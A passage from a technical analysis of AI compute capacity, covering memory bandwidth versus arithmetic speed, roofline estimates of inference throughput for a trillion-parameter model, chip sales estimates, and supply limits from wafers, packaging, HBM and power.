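| A100 (2020) | 312 | 1.56 | 40 | 200 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 3.35 | 80 | 295 |
| H200 (2024) | 989 | 4.8 | 141 | 206 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 8.0 | 180 | 281 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 22 | 288 | 182 |

Until 2022, arithmetic speed grew much faster than memory bandwidth. From the P100 to the H100, 16-bit speed rose 47-fold and bandwidth less than fivefold. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. An older Epoch AI analysis, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, found that bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years (1.18× a year), compared with every 2.3 years for computing performance.

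Since the H100, memory bandwidth has grown faster than 16-bit speed, reversing the earlier pattern. Bandwidth per package grew 6.6-fold from the H100 to Rubin, or 1.6× a year, compared with 1.4× a year for 16-bit speed. Extrapolating the older trend would have given less than a twofold gain in bandwidth over those four years.

Zhao and Liu write that arithmetic is still growing much faster than memory. That seems right if each chip runs in its fastest format. From the H100 in 8 bits to the B200 in 4 bits, arithmetic speed rose 4.5-fold and memory bandwidth only 2.4-fold. But a 4-bit weight takes half as many bytes as an 8-bit one, so the B200 can read 4.8 times as many weights per second, slightly more than the gain in arithmetic speed.

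Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### A trillion-parameter model on one rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies the roofline model to Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The hardware is one GB200 NVL72 rack, whose 72 GPUs together do 720,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and have 13.4 TB of memory with a bandwidth of 576 TB/s. Each user sends an 8,000-token prompt and receives a 1,000-token answer.

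At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 GB. Reading them once takes 0.868 milliseconds (500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s), so generating 1,000 tokens requires 868 milliseconds of weight reading, however many users share it. Reading one user's cache 1,000 times adds about 0.5 milliseconds. For a batch of *B* users, the times are:

| Stage | Arithmetic (ms) | Memory traffic (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 8,000 tokens | 1.0*B* | 0.9 + 0.0005*B* |
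| Generating 1,000 tokens | 0.3*B* or 0.5*B* | 868 + 0.5*B* |

Arithmetic speed limits how fast the rack reads prompts, while memory bandwidth limits how fast it generates answers. The rack can overlap the two stages by processing the next batch's prompts while it generates answers for the current one. The total time is then the larger of the two column sums.

The article gives two values for the arithmetic in generation. It derives 0.3*B* but puts 0.5*B* in its final formula. The calculation is easy to repeat:

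- **Weights.** The model uses only 32 billion of its parameters for any one token, which takes 64 billion operations. At the rack's 4-bit speed, this is 0.09 microseconds.
- **Attention.** In this step, the model compares the new token with all the earlier ones. With 61 layers and 64 attention heads, as in the published Kimi K2 design, and an average context of 8,500 tokens, attention takes about 68 billion operations (2 × 1,024 × 8,500 × 64 × 61). At the rack's 8-bit speed, half its 4-bit speed, this is 0.19 microseconds.

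The sum is 0.28 microseconds per token, or 0.28 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens, so 0.3 is the better value. The 0.5 may be a mistake, since the memory column has a term of the same size.

The correction moves the batch size at which the limit switches from memory to arithmetic:

$$1.5B = 869 + 0.5B \;\Rightarrow\; B \approx 870 \qquad\qquad 1.3B = 869 + 0.5B \;\Rightarrow\; B \approx 1{,}090$$

Beyond this point, adding users no longer raises the rack's total output. The maximum is 667,000 tokens per second with Epoch AI's value and 769,000 with the corrected one. With a batch of only 100 users, the rack would produce about 109,000, because each read of the weights would serve so few users.

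The switch comes this late partly because Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 3% of its weights for each token. Different tokens use different weights, so a large batch needs nearly all of them. A model that used every weight for every token would do about 31 times as much arithmetic per byte of weights at the same batch size.

### Calibration and growth

Real systems fall well short of these speeds. To estimate the gap, Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design, on Nvidia GPUs. The runs come from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public collection of inference tests. In the best fit, chips reach 65% of their peak FLOP/s and 30% of their peak bandwidth, and each step has a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. Before the fit, Epoch AI's model overestimated measured speeds by a factor of five on average.

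The 30% figure reflects the time GPUs spend sending data to one another as well as memory, because Epoch AI didn't model that communication separately. The fastest runs also used systems much smaller than a full rack, so the result for a whole rack is an extrapolation.

Dividing the arithmetic times by 0.65 and the memory times by 0.30 to account for these efficiencies also raises the switching point, from about 1,090 users to several thousand. Speculative decoding lowers it again, because a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, so the large model reads its weights fewer times. The figure of 870 is therefore useful for understanding the two limits, but it isn't a recommended number of users per rack.

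With speculative decoding and the fitted efficiencies included, Epoch AI estimates about 400,000 tokens per second per rack. It then adds up the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs sold by the end of 2025:

| Prompt length (tokens) | Output of all GB200s and GB300s (tokens per second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion |

The chips and their FLOP/s are the same in each row, but output falls 40-fold when prompts get 16 times longer. A forecast that converts FLOP/s into tokens at a fixed rate would miss this drop.

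Epoch AI estimates that the world's total computing capacity grows 3.4× a year and its total memory bandwidth 4.1×. In the long run, the slower of the two limits how much inference the world can do, so Epoch projects that inference capacity for a model of fixed size will grow 3.4× a year. In the short term, it expects growth closer to 4.1× for long prompts because they depend more on memory.

That expectation is hard to reconcile with the same article's calculation that at 25,000 tokens arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 users, because the arithmetic of attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. Which limit applies to long contexts depends on whether the model has to read the whole prompt afresh, as Epoch AI assumes in its example. An agent, however, usually adds a little text at a time to a context the model has already read. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes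 an agentic coding benchmark in which over 95% of the context comes from the cache.

When the context is already in the cache, little of the prompt is left to process, so generation takes most of the time. Kimi K2.6's cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, so a context of 262,000 tokens needs 9.2 GB. For each new token, the GB200 rack spends about 16 microseconds reading that cache and about 6 on the arithmetic of attention. Both times rise in proportion to the number of users, so batching can't make arithmetic the bottleneck.

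### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI has since built a measure around this kind of work. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) ("The total power of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year"), describes the workload most fully. The index estimates how many agentic requests a chip can serve at once, relative to a GB300, when each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process.

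By this measure, a GB300 is equivalent to about 25 H100s, according to Nexithon Technologies, although it has only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s of an H100. It is equivalent to 8 H200s, so an H200 is equivalent to about three H100s.

Memory capacity alone can produce gaps of this kind. Suppose an operator serves Kimi K2.6 with 262,000-token contexts. Each group of linked GPUs must hold one copy of the weights and can use its remaining memory for caches of 9.2 GB each.

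| System | Total memory (GB) | Left after weights (GB) | Users per GPU | Relative to H100 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 640 | 140 | 1.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 H200s | 1,128 | 628 | 8.5 | 4.5 | about 3 |
| 72 GB300s | 20,700 | 20,200 | 30 | 16 | about 25 |

The simple calculation leaves out arithmetic and communication, and Epoch AI's index may be based on a different model, so the last two columns shouldn't match exactly. But the calculation shows that an H100 performs so poorly because the weights fill more than three-quarters of the memory on a group of eight H100s.

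Nexithon Technologies reports that a GPU in a group of 72 has about 1.9 times the index capacity of one with the same silicon in a group of eight. This is partly because larger groups store and read fewer copies of the weights per GPU, and because fast links connect more of the chips.

Operators can ease the capacity shortage by keeping caches in cheaper storage outside the package. In a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius, adding shared flash storage to a group of eight B300s raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold. Without it, 60% of the prompt processing repeated work the system had already done. WEKA sells this kind of storage, but the mechanism is plausible, because chips have to recompute a cache that doesn't fit in memory, which increases the FLOP/s needed.

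In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales to estimate the 4.6-fold growth in agentic capacity mentioned earlier, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. The iXBT article gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026 and the 90% interval as 4.2× to 5.1×. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and GB300, provided about 73% of agentic capacity but only 50% of peak 8-bit speed. They therefore had about 2.7 times as much agentic capacity per peak 8-bit FLOP/s as the other chips in the total.

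The index measures what the hardware could do and excludes software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against the model Kimi K3, the GB300's real throughput was about half the prediction. The growth rate wouldn't change if every chip fell short by the same proportion, but if newer chips fall further short because their software is less mature, the 4.6× estimate is too high.

Other measurements suggest that the gap between generations is real. In InferenceX tests, SemiAnalysis found that a GB200 NVL72 outperformed H100s by up to 55 times at 75 tokens per second per user. Nvidia, which sells the hardware, reports that a GB300 rack serves up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as H200s. Both figures are best cases.

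Extending the 4.6× rate would overstate future growth. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, and the total can't keep growing faster than the additions to it. Future chips will probably bring smaller gains too. By the index, a GB300 GPU has 8 times the capacity of an H200, but a Vera Rubin GPU has only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

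### The H20

Nvidia's H20 is a good test of the H100-equivalent because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed but not its memory. It does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 15% as many as the H100, but has 96 GB of memory and 4.0 TB/s of bandwidth, 1.2 times the H100's.

The table applies the roofline model to a model with 30 billion 8-bit parameters, leaving out the KV cache. Speeds are total tokens per second across all users.

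| Work | H100 | H20 | H20 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | 33,000 | 4,900 | 0.15 |
| Generating for 1 user | 112 | 133 | 1.19 |
| Generating for 32 users | 3,570 | 4,270 | 1.19 |
| Generating for 256 users | 28,600 | 4,900 | 0.17 |

The H20 stays ahead until the batch reaches about 44 users, after which its arithmetic units are too slow. Long contexts would keep it ahead at larger batches, because each user's cache adds more to the memory traffic than to the arithmetic. An operator could also use H20s only for generation and process the prompts on faster chips. Zhao and Liu recommend separating the two stages, with hardware designed for each.

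China's total depends heavily on the measure used. Epoch AI estimates from sales that about 963,000 H20s shipped in 2024, which count as only 144,000 H100e. By memory bandwidth, the same chips equal about 1.15 million H100s, eight times as many. The lower number is the better guide to how large a model they could train. For serving a model to users, the right number is between the two and depends on batch size and context length.

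National comparisons based on FLOP/s do not account for memory bandwidth. IFP estimates that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI compute from 2026 production as China if no American chips reached China. The range reflects whether Blackwell chips are counted at their 8-bit or 4-bit speeds. Comparing memory bandwidth could give a different ratio.

### Chips that keep the model in SRAM

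Some designers avoid HBM and hold the model in SRAM, next to the arithmetic units. SemiAnalysis, in *InferenceX Articles*, names Nvidia's Groq LPU and chips from Cerebras and SambaNova as specialized chips with very low latency.

Cerebras makes the most extreme one, the WSE-3, a single chip the size of a wafer. youngju.dev (2026), a personal blog, lists it with 44 GB of SRAM, 21,000 TB/s of bandwidth and 125,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

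| WSE-3 compared with one H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Silicon area of compute die | 57 |
| 16-bit peak | 126 |
| Memory bandwidth | about 6,300 |
| Memory capacity | 0.55 |

One WSE-3 is equivalent to thousands of H100s or to about half of one, depending on which row of the table is used. Even the figure of 126 H100-equivalents is doubtful, because it would be much lower if Cerebras's peak includes a speedup from skipping zeros.

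The high bandwidth makes these chips very fast for a single user. They don't need large batches, since by the listed figures a WSE-3 does only six operations in the time it takes to read a byte. The small capacity makes them a poor fit for large models with long contexts. Storing Kimi K2.6's 500 GB of weights would take 12 wafers, and the remaining 28 GB would hold the caches of three users with 262,000-token contexts. Each additional wafer would hold fewer than five more of these caches, while an additional GB300 would hold about 31.

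Groq's chips are smaller, so even a modest model's weights must be spread over many of them. Caballo Compute's *InferBench* lists about 230 megabytes of SRAM and an estimated 80 TB/s of bandwidth per chip. A 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits would need at least 304 chips, though it fits on one H100. Dividing the chips' combined bandwidth by the model's size gives a limit of about 350,000 tokens per second for one user. A real system would be far slower, because communication between hundreds of chips takes far longer than reading the weights. Measuring these chips by bandwidth would therefore be as misleading as measuring them by FLOP/s.

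New process nodes will add little capacity to chips that hold model weights in SRAM as long as SRAM cells stay the same size. When Cerebras moved from 7 nm to 5 nm, the SRAM on its wafer grew by only 10%, from 40 GB to 44 GB. These chips avoid the HBM shortage but use leading-edge silicon instead. The 12 wafers that hold one copy of Kimi K2.6 could otherwise supply several hundred H100-sized dies.

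## How many chips can be made

Total AI compute now grows mostly because manufacturers make more chips, rather than faster ones. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, and that the combined computing power of each quarter's shipments doubled to 2 million H100e. Computing power per chip therefore rose only about 21% (2 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 1.21). On a logarithmic scale, the extra chips account for 72% of the growth.

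The gain per chip came from a shift to more powerful models. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of the newer TPU 8i during its fiscal third quarter. A single quarter is a poor basis for a growth rate, since doubling every quarter would mean 16-fold growth in a year.

Nvidia's sales cover a longer period. The table adds up estimates that Epoch AI made in January 2026, counting each B200 as 2.5 H100e.

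| Fourth quarter | Nvidia AI chips sold | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 174,000 | 77,000 | 0.44 |
| 2023 | 466,000 | 450,000 | 0.96 |
| 2024 | 1,208,000 | 1,233,000 | 1.02 |

In 2023, the switch from the A100 to the H100 more than doubled computing power per chip, and the number of chips rose 2.7×. In 2024, the number of chips rose 2.6×, but computing power per chip hardly changed because the weak H20 held the average down. Excluding the H20 and other versions Nvidia made for China, unit sales doubled and computing power per chip rose 1.4×, so volume still accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in total computing power.

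### Estimating sales from revenue

Chip designers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell. For Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue:

$$\text{chips sold} = \frac{\text{compute revenue} \times \text{hardware share} \times \text{share from this chip}}{\text{average price}}$$

Nvidia reports its compute revenue every quarter and gives hints about which chips it came from. Prices come from news reports and analysts. For example, Nvidia had $102.3 billion of compute revenue in the fiscal year to January 2025. About 97% of that came from hardware, and the H20 made up about 13% of the hardware revenue. Dividing the H20 revenue by a price of roughly $12,200 gives 1.06 million chips. The plausible price range of $10,000 to $15,000 gives 0.86 to 1.29 million. Analysts cited by Reuters put H20 shipments in 2024 at about 1 million.

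Nvidia has also disclosed some totals. Its chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two errors partly cancel, so in H100e the model's total is only about 7% below Nvidia's. (Nvidia's statement actually gave 6 million Blackwells, because it counted the two dies in each package separately.)

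According to Epoch AI's changelog (2026), correcting a bug in the Nvidia model pushed its count of H100s and H200s above the number Nvidia disclosed, so the researchers raised their price assumptions to compensate. The model's Hopper total is therefore not an independent check on Nvidia's, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

Estimates for other designers have changed more. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36% because it now assumed a faster switch to newer models, though its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%. That month it also wrote in its data table that it was relatively confident Amazon had shipped more than 2 million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025. Two months later, it used figures disclosed by Amazon and cut its estimate from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. This lowered the world total at the time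 by roughly 0.7 million H100e, or about 5%.

### Why growth is 2.5× in one estimate and 3.3× in another

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown 3.3× a year since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% confidence interval of 2.7× to 4.1× for this estimate. The October estimate of 2.5× is for growth in the capacity sold each quarter since 2024.

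Most of the difference comes from the starting year. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales of computing capacity grew roughly 6× in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT. If sales grew 6× that year and 2.5× in each of the next two, the total increase would be 37.5×, or about 3.35× a year. Starting in 2024 instead of 2022 leaves out the surge and lowers the average growth rate.

After a surge in sales, total capacity grows faster than sales for a while because the older capacity is small compared with the new sales. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, growth in total capacity will fall towards the same rate.

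Over five years, growth of 3.3× a year gives a 391-fold increase and growth of 2.5× gives a 98-fold increase. The lower rate is the better starting point for a forecast, because 2023 combined a very low base with a switch to a much faster chip. But the period since 2024 isn't typical either, because it ends before Nvidia recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

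### A model with four supplies

A manufacturer needs leading-edge wafers, packaging capacity and HBM to make an AI chip, and an operator needs a data center with enough power to run it. Extra wafers don't help if there is no memory to go with them, so the smallest supply sets the limit:

$$\text{packages} = \min\left(\frac{W \times d \times y_d \times y_p}{n},\ \ C \times c \times y_p,\ \ \frac{H \times y_p}{h},\ \ \frac{P}{p}\right)$$

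Here *W* is the number of logic wafers available for AI, *d* the number of dies per wafer, and *n* the number of compute dies per package. *C* is the number of CoWoS wafers, and *c* the number of packages on each. *H* is the supply of HBM, and *h* the amount per package. *P* is the available power, and *p* the power per package. The yields *y*<sub>d</sub> and *y*<sub>p</sub> are the shares of dies and packages that work.

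The first three terms come from rearranging formulas that Epoch AI uses to calculate how much of each component the designers consumed. The power term limits how many chips operators can use, rather than how many a factory can make.

As an example, take a package similar to Nvidia's B300, with two 800 mm² dies and eight HBM stacks that hold 288 GB in total.

- **Logic.** A 300 mm wafer has room for about 62 such dies, after a 3 mm loss at the edge. If 80% of them work, the wafer yields about 50 good dies, enough for 25 packages. With a packaging yield of 97%, 24 of these work.
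- **Packaging.** The dies cover 1,600 mm² and the memory stacks, at 121 mm² each, cover another 968 mm². With some space between them, the package needs a piece of wiring about 52 mm square. About 16 such squares fit on a CoWoS wafer, and 15.5 become working packages.
- **Memory.** Each working package uses about 297 GB of HBM, including what is lost in failed packages.

The next table applies these numbers to Epoch AI's estimates of supply in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars, so the table converts its estimate of $11.2 billion to gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte.

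| Supply | Needed for 1 million packages | World supply in the quarter | Packages this could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm-class logic wafers | 41,500 | 640,000 | 15.4 million |
| CoWoS wafers | 64,400 | about 200,000 | 3.1 million |
| HBM | 297 million GB | about 750 million GB | 2.5 million |

HBM has the lowest limit, with packaging not far above it. Which of the two is lower depends on the price of HBM. At $10 per gigabyte, the same revenue would buy enough HBM for 3.8 million packages, and packaging would have the lowest limit instead.

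The scarcest input also affects which chip adds the most compute. A B300 uses 288 GB of HBM to provide about 2.5 H100e, or 115 GB per H100e, while an H100 uses 80 GB. When HBM is short, switching from H100s to B300s therefore lowers the total peak FLOP/s that the available memory can support, although it raises inference capacity. Rubin has as much memory as the B300 but about four times the H100's 16-bit speed, so it needs about 71 GB per H100e. Switching from the B300 to Rubin would allow 1.6 times as much peak compute from the same HBM supply.

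### Leading-edge wafers and EUV machines

To estimate the supply of logic wafers, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each node by an assumed price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $10.08 billion from the 5 nm family. At $17,500 per wafer, that is 576,000 wafers, and if TSMC makes 90% of the world's supply, the world total is 640,000. For TSMC's 3 nm wafers, the same method gives estimates 4 to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's in each quarter of 2025.

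AI chips use few of these wafers. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025, up from 7% in 2024. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone uses more 3 nm wafers than all four designers combined. TSMC can therefore make more AI chips by giving them a larger share of its wafers, without building new factories.

If compute sales keep growing 2.5× a year and new dies get 1.2× faster each year, the number of dies has to grow about 2.1× a year. The supply of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers grew only about 1.3× from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. At these rates, AI would need every leading-edge wafer within about five years.

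TSMC plans to increase 2 nm capacity by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028 and to launch five new fabs in 2026, according to *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026). That would nearly triple 2 nm capacity in two years. But 2 nm production began only in 2025, so the 70% starts from a low base and would overstate overall growth in leading-edge wafers.

The supply of EUV lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, limits how many factories TSMC and its competitors can equip. Europe 2031, a scenario whose *Compute Forecast* draws on the one for AI 2027, assumes that the world will have about 700 EUV machines by 2031. In theory, these could make enough chips between 2026 and 2031 to fill 780 to 870 gigawatts (GW) of data centers. If half the machines' capacity went to AI, the AI chips would fill 390 to 430 GW, compared with about 30 GW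 of AI data centers at the start of 2026. This estimate builds on one by the chip researcher Dylan Patel. If it is right, the supply of EUV machines allows several more years of growth, though in some forecasts it slows growth sharply by 2031.

### Packaging capacity

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity. Analysts' estimates, as collected by Epoch AI, rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Estimates for the following years vary widely:

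| Estimate | 2026 (wafers a month) | Later | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce's industry estimates | over 106,000 | 227,000 in 2027 | 2.1× |
| *China Times* | over 130,000 | 200,000 in 2027 | 1.5× |
| Taiwanese press | 130,000 | 260,000 at the end of 2028 | 1.4× |

The rows come, in order, from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* and TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*. Chang and Chao report that TSMC expects its CoWoS and SoIC capacity to grow by more than 80% a year through 2027. Growth of 80% a year from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 would give 126,000 at the end of 2026 and 227,000 at the end of 2027, which matches the target in the first row.

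Even this growth would not quite support another 2.5× a year. If the compute on each CoWoS wafer grows 1.2× a year, in line with the speed of each die, then 1.8× growth in wafers gives about 2.2× growth in compute. Unused capacity or other suppliers could make up some of the difference. TecnoAndroid reports that Intel's EMIB-T could provide the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027, which would be less than a tenth of TSMC's target.

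Tom's Hardware reports that some chipmaking tools now take up to eight months to arrive, compared with three to six months before. Testing finished packages could also limit output if manufacturers don't add enough test equipment, though the four-supply model doesn't include it. A Blackwell chip reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper chip, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

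### High-bandwidth memory

Micron, one of the three main makers of HBM, put the world market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. The market grew 1.9× in dollars, but growth in gigabytes would differ if prices changed. Epoch AI estimates that the four large US designers used about 66% of the supply in 2024 and 90% in 2025. Nvidia's use nearly tripled, partly because a B300 has 3.6 times as much memory as an H100.

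AI designers can no longer get much more HBM by outbidding other buyers, as they could when those buyers took a third of the supply. Future growth has to come from new output. Memory makers can shift production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, but other products then run short of memory. In October 2026, Business Standard's *After memory, AI drives up chip costs* reported that AI data centers' demand for memory had already raised smartphone and laptop prices.

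TSMC's plans for larger packages will affect demand for HBM too. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* reports that today's 5.5-reticle package holds up to 12 memory stacks. The planned 14-reticle package would hold 20, about a third fewer per unit of packaging area, although each stack will probably have more capacity.

Buyers can also stockpile HBM, so one quarter's supply doesn't strictly limit that quarter's production. Chinese companies bought heavily before US export controls took effect at the end of December 2024. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung sent about 7 million stacks to China that month. At eight stacks per package, that would be enough for about 875,000 Huawei 910Cs.

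Some memory ends up in chips that their makers can't sell. Export controls left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in 2025, and Reuters reported that it held another 700,000 H200s at the end of the year, probably for Chinese customers. Together these contain about 160 million GB of HBM, roughly 7% of the world's 2025 output, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. A forecast based on components would count these chips as new computing capacity well before anyone could use them, and they may never be used.

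### Power and money

Servers, networking and cooling roughly double the power an AI chip needs, according to Epoch AI. A million packages that draw 1,100 watts each would therefore need about 2.2 GW of data center capacity. If all the HBM from the last quarter of 2025 had gone into such packages, they would have needed 5.5 GW.

Power doesn't have to grow as fast as compute, because chips become more efficient. If performance per watt grows 1.3 to 1.4× a year, 2.5× annual growth in compute sales requires the power added each year to grow 1.8 to 1.9×. Power capacity at the largest data centers is growing faster than this. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or 2.3× a year. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the single-site record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or 3.3× a year. The ratio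 of these rates is 1.4×, consistent with the trend in efficiency. But single-site records don't show how much power is available in total, since developers may be concentrating chips in fewer places.

Companies have begun to secure power and financing several years ahead. CRN reports that Broadcom and two investment firms have partnered to provide more than 20 GW of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

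In the four-supply model, buyers can always pay for everything the factories make. If performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year, spending on chips has to grow about 1.7× a year to sustain 2.5× annual growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. Two more years of 1.7× growth would bring it to nearly $3 trillion, so money could become the tightest limit even if the physical supplies keep up.

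### Which supply is tightest

Packaging was probably the scarcest input in 2023. Buyers reportedly faced a widespread shortage of H100s, and TSMC ended the year with about a fifth of the CoWoS capacity it would have two years later. Epoch AI's component estimates begin in 2024 and show the limit moving from packaging to memory. The table gives the share of world supply that the four US designers used.

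| Supply | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| HBM | 64% | 85% | 97% |

Packaging constraints eased because TSMC nearly doubled CoWoS capacity during 2025. At the same time, Nvidia moved to chips with much more memory. The CoWoS average combines two versions of the technology. Stocks of the older version, CoWoS-S, built up in mid-2025, while the newer CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, remained in short supply.

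The 97% figure for HBM is uncertain because Epoch AI had to guess how much memory was in Nvidia's unsold inventory and when Nvidia bought it. The full-year result is more reliable. In Epoch AI's simulations, the four designers' HBM use in 2025 exceeded the estimated supply only about 5% of the time.

Memory was probably still in the shortest supply in late 2026, with packaging close behind. The memory shortage had spread to consumer electronics by October. TSMC was reportedly considering raising prices by up to 20% for CoWoS packaging and 5 to 10% for advanced wafers, though it hadn't confirmed either increase. The possible wafer increase suggests that advanced wafers are becoming scarcer too. Power limits particular sites, but it doesn't yet seem to limit total chip sales, because buyers are still competing for all the packages TSMC can make. Power may have a larger effect on how soon buyers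 can switch the chips on.

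## From installed chips to useful and effective compute

Chips that have power still perform far fewer operations than their rated maximum, and only a small share of them work on any one model. A forecast therefore needs estimates of utilization and of how owners allocate their chips. Forecasting effective compute also requires an estimate of algorithmic efficiency, the least certain number in the calculation.

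### Where the operations go

Chips lose much of their peak speed waiting for memory, but they can also fall far short of the limit that memory bandwidth sets. Generating each token with GLM-5, an open model, requires reading about 21 GB of weights in a 4-bit format. SemiAnalysis calculates that a server with eight B200s could read them fast enough to generate 3,047 tokens per second for one user, but the best result with conventional software was 256 tokens per second.

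Most of the gap comes from delays. Conventional software runs a model as thousands of small GPU programs, one after another, and starting and synchronizing each one takes time. Memory latency also hasn't fallen, although bandwidth has grown two- to threefold per chip generation. TileRT, which merges the whole calculation into one continuous program, reached 494 tokens per second on eight B200s at 8-bit precision, but it serves only one user at a time.

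Uneven load also wastes capacity. Quilici and colleagues describe a test on GB200s in which each of four GPUs held a private part of the KV cache. Requests often reached a GPU that didn't have their earlier context, which then had to process that context again. The system found only 29% of the context in its caches, although 96% was possible.

Chips can also be idle because nobody has sent them work. When Epoch AI estimates how many chips each developer uses, it counts rented chips as "used" even when they are idle.

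### Model FLOP utilization

The usual measure of utilization in training is model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of peak speed that goes to operations the model strictly needs:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{operations per token} \times \text{tokens per second}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s per chip}}$$

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Chips sometimes repeat operations to save memory. MFU doesn't count the repeats, so it can understate how busy a chip is.

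Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. With 405 billion parameters, this took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reported an MFU of 38 to 43% on up to 16,384 H100s, measured while the run was going normally. It also reported a total of 30.84 million GPU-hours, which gives an average over the whole job:

$$\frac{3.79 \times 10^{25}}{30.84 \times 10^6 \times 3{,}600 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14}} \approx 35\%$$

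The lower average probably reflects failures, restarts and other time when the GPUs weren't training at full speed. It is the better number for a forecast that multiplies chips by calendar time.

The same calculation works for two later runs. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours for the main training of DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Meta reported a speed of 390 trillion operations per second per GPU for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released.

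| Run | GPUs | Format | Trillion FLOP/s per GPU | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of peak in format used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100s | 16-bit | 380–430 | 38–43% | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s | mostly 8-bit | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | 32,000 H100s | 8-bit | 390 | 39% | 20% |

The two 8-bit runs got no more operations per second out of each GPU than the 16-bit run. The shorter format may still have helped, because both later models are mixture-of-experts models, which need more traffic between chips. But a forecaster who multiplied the 8-bit peak by a utilization of 40% would have overestimated the compute of either 8-bit run about twofold.

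Much less is known about newer runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the training compute of closed frontier models is limited after early 2025. Assuming 35 to 40% of the 16-bit peak is reasonable for H100s, but only a guess for large Blackwell clusters.

### Why large clusters are harder to use

In the most common way of spreading training over many chips, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes part of the batch, the set of tokens used for one update to the model. The groups then exchange their results. If a developer doubles the number of groups and keeps the batch the same size, each group does half as much arithmetic but exchanges about the same amount of data.

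If a training step takes 10 seconds of arithmetic and 1 second of communication that can't overlap with it, the chips spend 91% of their time on arithmetic. Doubling the number of chips cuts the arithmetic to 5 seconds but leaves the communication at 1 second, so the share falls to 83%. Meta saw a smaller drop when it went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, with model FLOP utilization (MFU) falling from 43% to 41%. Developers can compensate by enlarging the batch, but beyond some size the extra tokens improve each update to the model very little.

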